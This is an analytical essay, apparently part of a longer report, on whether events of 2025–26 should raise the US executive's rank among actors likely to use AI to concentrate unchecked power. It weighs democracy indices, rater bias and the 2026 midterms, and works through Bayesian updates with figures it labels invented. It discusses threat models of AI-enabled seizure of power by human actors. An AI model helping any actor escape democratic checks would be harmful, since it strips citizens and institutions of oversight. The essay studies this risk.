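| May a company refuse a lawful military use of its AI? | Legitimacy | Its refusal can restrain the state, but nobody elected it |
| Who decides whether a model is neutral? | Legitimacy | People who distrust companies and people who distrust governments want different judges |

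Here, concentrated power means large and *unchecked* power, which settles part of the argument about legitimacy. Officials' obedience to a president doesn't meet that definition if voters can still remove him and courts can still stop him, but his escape from those checks does, even by lawful means. Supporters of presidential control can accept both points, because the case for obeying an elected president fails if he can decide who wins the next election.

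This makes some evidence from 2025 and 2026 more useful than the rest. Some readers will see the dismissal of a trade commissioner as accountability, and others will see it as a power grab. On either view, it is harder to defend putting citizens' voter registrations at risk through unreliable data, as the expanded SAVE system could, or a DOGE employee's agreement with a group that wanted to overturn election results.

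## Did the events justify ranking US officials higher?

The events of 2025 justified a higher estimate of the risk that the US executive would use AI to concentrate power, because they showed how weak some of the checks on a president were. Whether they also justified a higher ranking depends on which actor was ranked just above the US executive and how much the same events should have changed the estimate for that actor.

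The case for a higher place has three premises:

1. The events revealed that US officials wanted unchecked power, or that the checks on them had weakened.
2. Such a wish, or weaker checks, make it more likely that someone will later use AI to concentrate power.
3. They raise that likelihood more for US officials than for the other actors in the ranking.

The evidence supports a higher estimate of the risk from the US executive, but ranking it higher also requires a comparison with other actors.

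### Did the checks weaken?

Annual democracy scores based on a fixed scale give a better idea of how much changed overall than individual incidents, which can be picked to make a government look dangerous or harmless.

The V-Dem Institute, at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks researchers who know a country well to score several hundred features of its politics, typically with five or more scoring each feature. It combines their scores into indices that run from 0 to 1. The institute's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset* reports that the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 on the Liberal Democracy Index, which covers elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. That was about three times the next largest fall of any country that year. Only 36 of the index's more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789 show a larger drop from the year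 before. The 2025 score is an estimate with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62, but even the top of that range is far below the 2024 score.

The component scores matter more here than the overall score. In the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. This fits the record of 2025 and 2026, when judges blocked several of Trump's measures and Congress blocked very little. The elections score hardly changed, but V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in years that have one, so the 2025 score was still based on their assessment of the 2024 election.

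Freedom House, a Washington organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, found a much smaller change. It lowered the US score from 84 to 81 out of 100 and still rates the country Free. No other Free country lost more points, though Bulgaria lost as many, according to *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). The US score had already been falling under presidents of both parties, and only a quarter of its 12-point decline over two decades happened in 2025.

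Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, regularly asks several hundred colleagues to rate it from 0 to 100. The average rating was 67 in November 2024, 55 in February 2025 and 53 that April, the lowest since the surveys began in 2017. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that it had recovered to 60 by July 2026. The table also includes the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which the Pew Research Center presents alongside the V-Dem and Freedom House scores.

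| Measure | Scale | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | 0–1 | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 (2025) | 24% |
| Bright Line Watch experts | 0–100 | 67 (November 2024) | 53 (April 2025) | 21% |
| Freedom House | 0–100 | 84 (2024) | 81 (2025) | 4% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 0–10 | 7.85 (2024) | 7.65 (2025) | 3% |

All four ratings fell, but by very different amounts, partly because they count different things. Freedom House adds up 25 questions worth four points each, and many of them have little to do with the presidency, so a bad year for Congress can lower the total by only a few points. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), for instance, gives full marks for the fairness of the last presidential and congressional elections, but only two points out of four for whether elected representatives determine policy. V-Dem's score for Congress is more relevant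 than any of the totals to whether a president is escaping the checks on his power.

These scores measure opportunity and are weak evidence of motive. Trump's own words are more direct evidence. The V-Dem Institute quotes him as telling an interviewer in January 2026 that the only limit to his powers was "his own morality". It also notes that after the Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs, he imposed a new 10% global tariff under a different law. V-Dem treats this as getting around the court. But complying with a ruling and then looking for another statute is also what losing litigants normally do, and courts can review the new tariff too.

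### Can the raters be trusted?

Most of these numbers are the opinions of academics, and most American academics are not Republicans. *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing*, published on the conservative opinion site Liberty Nation, criticizes all three main ratings on these grounds and notes that George Soros's foundations help fund V-Dem. A funder's politics are weak evidence that the scores are wrong. The objection to the raters is stronger, because many of the questions require judging what a president is entitled to do.

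V-Dem's report, for example, describes unitary executive theory as "a fringe constitutional doctrine", and a few months later the Supreme Court accepted much of it in *Slaughter*. The country experts who score the indicators didn't write that sentence. But an expert who shared its view would probably score the dismissal of a commissioner as the loss of a check, while one who agreed with Chief Justice Roberts might see voters gaining control of an agency. Adding more experts won't correct for the effect of such views on the scores if nearly all of them share the first view.

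Scores can also fall where nothing has changed, if years of news about backsliding lead experts to judge the same conduct more harshly. V-Dem found that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015, which counts against a general shift toward harsher scoring. But experts on the United States could still have become harsher, since different people score each country. Bright Line Watch adjusts its experts' forecasts for what it calls their record of excess pessimism.

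Dislike of Trump alone would not explain why experts raised their ratings by seven points while he was still in office. Federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors also judged the rule of law in early 2026 to be at its lowest in at least a decade. Brendan Nyhan, who helps run Bright Line Watch, said in Dartmouth's *Legal Experts Say Rule of Law Has Hit a 10-Year Low* (2026) that experts "across the political spectrum" saw important threats. Among the public, 32% of both Republicans and Democrats told Bright Line Watch in July 2026 that the country has unfair elections and weak checks, though they may well have had different culprits in mind.

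Politics still strongly affects the ratings. In September 2025, Democrats rated American democracy at 43.6 on average and Republicans at 58.5, then the widest gap on record, according to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025). People also change their ratings of past years. Democrats rated 2017 at 56 at the time but at 63 when they looked back in 2026. They rated 2024 at 62 that year and at 52 two years later, presumably because they now knew how the election had ended. Politics can sway people who rank possible power grabbers in the same way, so they should ask what they would have concluded if a president they had voted for had done the same things.

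The election of 3 November 2026 is the best evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's rating. Democrats won both houses of Congress, as MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026) reports. Trump, who had campaigned almost daily against that outcome, said afterwards that he was "absolutely willing to accept those results", according to International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026). From 3 January 2027 the new House majority can issue subpoenas and begin impeachment proceedings, although Hindustan Times' *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* (2026) notes that the president can veto its bills. V-Dem had blamed the decline mainly on Congress's unwillingness to investigate the president, and the newly elected Congress will probably investigate him.

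That doesn't mean the checks are back to where they were. A headline in CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) reports that Trump ordered a Justice Department probe "on impeachment threats", which is a worrying response to a power the constitution gives Congress. A new majority also can't undo *Slaughter* by holding hearings. The premise that the checks weakened holds up well for 2025, but by the end of 2026 it needed a good deal of qualification.

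### Does backsliding lead to AI-enabled power concentration?

The V-Dem Institute currently finds democracy or liberty declining in 44 countries, 28 of which were democracies when the decline began. Democracy has already broken down in 15 of those 28 (54%), and V-Dem concludes that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to collapse than to survive.

That conclusion is based on a list that excludes countries whose decline has stopped. South Korea, for example, left it after surviving President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt at martial law in 2024. V-Dem also counts ten countries that have turned around and are improving, nine of which were democracies when their decline began. Five of the nine (Botswana, Brazil, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland) recovered before democracy broke down. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia lost democracy and quickly regained it, though Zambia has since slipped again.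 Benin lost it and hasn't regained it. Adding these nine to the 28 gives 19 breakdowns in 37 cases, or 51%, and several of those breakdowns didn't last. Including declines that stalled without reversing, as in Mongolia, would lower the rate further. But eight of the 13 democracies that are still declining joined the list only this year or last, so some of them may still break down.

Freedom House's findings are more encouraging, since 76 of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005 have stayed Free. Both findings can be true because most democracies never start to decline seriously, but those that do are in real danger. V-Dem still classes the United States as a democracy, and near even odds of remaining one would be a reasonable starting estimate if its decline resembled the others. The American decline has been much faster, however. V-Dem calculates that Trump lowered the country's score as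 much in one year as Orbán lowered Hungary's in over four. But American courts, states and opposition parties were stronger at the start than those of most countries on the list, and the opposition has just won an election.

One objection to ranking US officials higher is that ordinary democratic backsliding isn't AI-enabled power concentration. Leaders in Hungary and Venezuela weakened the checks on their power without advanced AI, and most leaders who do this will never control an army of robots. An event can therefore be strong evidence that a country is backsliding but only modest evidence that its president will use AI to gain unchecked power.

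Backsliding still matters to the risk from AI because it weakens the institutions that would have to stop a loyal AI workforce. Congress would have to forbid it or refuse to pay for it, inspectors would have to find out whom it obeyed, and judges would have to order changes. Rozenshtein's mechanisms also work much better for a president whom nobody inside the executive branch can refuse. AI could also make backsliding harder to reverse. In Brazil, Poland, Guatemala and Botswana, democracy recovered after an opposition won an election and officials let it take office. A leader who no longer needed those officials would find it easier to stay in power after losing an election.

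Another objection is that the AI of 2025 was too weak to matter. DOGE's tools did little more than search and sort documents, so the year shouldn't be treated as a trial run of an AI-enabled coup. But it still provides evidence about motive and opportunity, which don't depend on how good the models were. A president who replaces officials for saying no while he still needs people to carry out his orders will presumably be at least as willing to replace them when he needs fewer. The importance of this evidence depends on whether the checks are still weak when the technology arrives. It deserves a lot of weight if AI may soon build its own successors, as Amodei believes, but little if that is 20 years away, since American checks have weakened and recovered before.

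Trump's term also ends in January 2029. Bright Line Watch asked its experts to predict their ratings for 2032. They expected 72 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with it wins. The experts' own politics may explain the small difference between the first two figures, but can hardly explain the 18-point difference between the two Republicans. These forecasts suggest that most of the damage is reversible, because the rating was 67 before Trump returned to office, but that it could outlast him if he chooses his successor.

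### A worked update

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move an estimate. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, gives the new odds.

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has published an estimate for the US executive alone (Davidson's 10% was for the whole country). Suppose a ranker gives the US executive a 5% chance of concentrating power with AI and gives a rival actor 8%. She judges that the events of 2025 were twice as likely to happen if the executive will concentrate power this way than if it won't.

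- Old odds: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053
- New odds: 0.053 × 2 = 0.105
- New probability: 0.105 ÷ 1.105 = 9.5%

The executive passes the rival, which stays at 8%. The order changes at any likelihood ratio above about 1.65, which is the rival's odds (0.087) divided by the executive's old odds. That is weak evidence by most standards, so a mildly alarming year is enough to reverse the order of two actors this close together.

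Suppose the same events are also evidence about the rival, with a ratio of 1.5. The rival's odds then rise from 0.087 to 0.130, which is a probability of 11.5%. The rival still ranks above the executive, even though the ranker has nearly doubled her estimate for the executive. The executive would need a ratio of about 2.5 to pass the rival.

Whether the executive should move up therefore depends on whom it is compared with. The events in Washington barely change the estimate for the Chinese Communist Party. Freedom House gave China 9 out of 100 both before and after 2025, and a party with so few checks can't lose many more. Someone who had ranked China only slightly ahead would have good reason to reverse the order. For company leaders, many of the same events raise the estimate too. Musk led DOGE while he ran an AI company, and weaker independent regulators constrain chief executives less,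 at least while they stay on good terms with the president. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic lowers the estimate, because it is evidence that company leaders are easier to punish than they seemed. The case for raising US officials is thus fairly strong relative to China but doubtful relative to company leaders.

China's stability also explains why a large change in the US score doesn't determine the ranking order. Even after its worst year on record, the United States had a Freedom House score nine times China's. A ranker who had China far ahead on motive and opportunity can accept everything V-Dem reports and still keep China ahead. If the rival were at 20% instead of 8%, it would stay ahead unless the ratio for the executive exceeded 4.75.

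Evidence can also lower an estimate. Suppose the ranker thinks a president who will later concentrate power is 0.8 times as likely to lose a midterm election and accept the result as one who won't. If this happens, the estimate for the executive drops from 9.5% to 7.8%, just behind the 8% rival again. The order can change twice in two years because the estimates are so close.

### Why three events aren't three pieces of evidence

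DOGE's access to data, the president's wider claims of power, and his closer ties with technology firms probably have a common cause, which is a president who wants firm control of everything near him. They are therefore probably not three separate reasons to worry. If each had a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying them would give 8 and raise the executive from 5% to 30%. That would be correct only if, for a given kind of president, each event were no more likely once the others had happened.

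Suppose that some presidents are assertive in this sense. They include 80% of the presidents who would later concentrate power with AI, and 40% of those who never would, perhaps because they sincerely believe in unitary executive theory. An assertive president causes each of the three events with a probability of 90%, and any other president with a probability of 10%. (These figures are invented too.)

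| Evidence | Probability if he will concentrate power | Probability if he won't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 | 1.76 |
| All three, wrongly multiplied | 0.74³ = 0.41 | 0.42³ = 0.07 | 5.5 |
| All three, counted properly | 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.1³ = 0.58 | 0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.1³ = 0.29 | 2.0 |

Multiplying the events' likelihood ratios as if they were independent would raise the executive to 22%, but accounting for their overlap raises it only to 9.5%. One event already strongly suggests that the president is assertive, so the others add little. Even a hundred more events of the same kind couldn't push the combined ratio above 2, because assertive presidents are only twice as common in one group as in the other. A higher ratio would require evidence of something that an assertive but law-abiding president would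 be unlikely to do, such as refusing to leave office after losing an election.

Rankers can make the same mistake with the democracy indices. V-Dem's report discusses DOGE and the dismissal of inspectors general, so a ranker who has already counted those events shouldn't also count the fall in V-Dem's score. V-Dem, Freedom House and Bright Line Watch also aren't independent of each other, since their raters follow the same news and many belong to the same profession. The indices are most useful for checking whether the ranker's reading of the year differs greatly from other observers'.

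### Should a ranking list people or offices?

In May 2025 the programmer Jordan Fisher published *Liberty by Design*, a short book about governing a society in which machines do most of the work. Fisher (2025) argues that the United States should "assume that one day we'll elect a would-be tyrant" and build a government that would survive one. He doubts that laws alone will be strong enough once leaders no longer need human cooperation, so he wants Congress and the courts to have their own AI and oversee an automated executive as fast as it acts.

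On this advice, events that reveal only Trump's motives, such as his remark about his own morality, shouldn't change where the *office* of president ranks. *Slaughter* should change it, and so should any purchase of AI systems that obey the president before the law. A new majority in Congress should lower the estimate, but only until the next election that the president's party wins.

Fisher's assumption is meant for designing institutions and works less well for estimating probabilities. An engineer assumes that a bridge will one day carry its maximum load, but that doesn't show how likely the bridge is to collapse next week. Fisher's assumption also has to apply to every actor in the ranking. A would-be tyrant may already run a leading AI company or the Chinese Communist Party, or may one day do so. Once the assumption covers every actor, their order depends entirely on means and opportunity.

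It would be better to publish two rankings, one of people and one of offices, because a president's conduct matters most in the short run and the rules matter most in the long run. The events of 2025 moved the US executive up in a ranking of people, though it should already have dropped back somewhat. In a ranking of offices, the rise is smaller and came mostly in June 2026, with the *Slaughter* decision. A single list mixes the two, so readers can't tell whether a new president should change it.

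Naming offices rather than individuals also makes it easier for people with different politics to agree. Fisher worries that discussion of AI policy has become partisan, and a list of names would make that worse.

### Likelihood, severity and reach

Some rankers care more about how bad an outcome would be than about how likely it is. A simple way to combine the two is to multiply the probability by the number of people who would end up under unchecked rule. The next table does this for the US executive and for the Chinese Communist Party, which takes the role of the rival at 8%. The home populations are about 340 million for the United States and 1.4 billion for China. The "worldwide" row assumes, for illustration, a 20% chance that a seizure of power in the United States would spread to all 8.2 billion people, and a 10% chance that one in China would.

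| Measure | US executive before 2025 | US executive after the update | Chinese Communist Party | First after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | 5% | 9.5% | 8% | US executive |
| Expected number of people, home country only | 17 million | 32 million | 112 million | Chinese Communist Party |
| Expected number of people, with worldwide reach | 96 million | 182 million | 166 million | US executive |

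If power stays inside national borders, China comes first by a wide margin. No plausible reading of 2025 would change that, because the US executive would need a probability of about 33%, which means a likelihood ratio of more than 9. If power can spread, the American lead in AI matters, and the two are close enough for the events of 2025 to reverse their order. That result depends mostly on the 20% and 10% assigned to the two countries; with 15% for both, China would stay ahead. Davidson's argument that a would-be world ruler should start in the United States supports a difference of this kind, but nobody has good evidence about its size.

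Counting people under unchecked rule also involves an unstated moral choice about which harms matter most. Most Chinese citizens have little political freedom to lose, so a ranker who counts only additional harm will lower China's figures and may put the US executive first in every row. A ranker who thinks the worst harm is making unchecked rule permanent will raise China's figures, because AI could take away the next generation's chance to win its freedom there.
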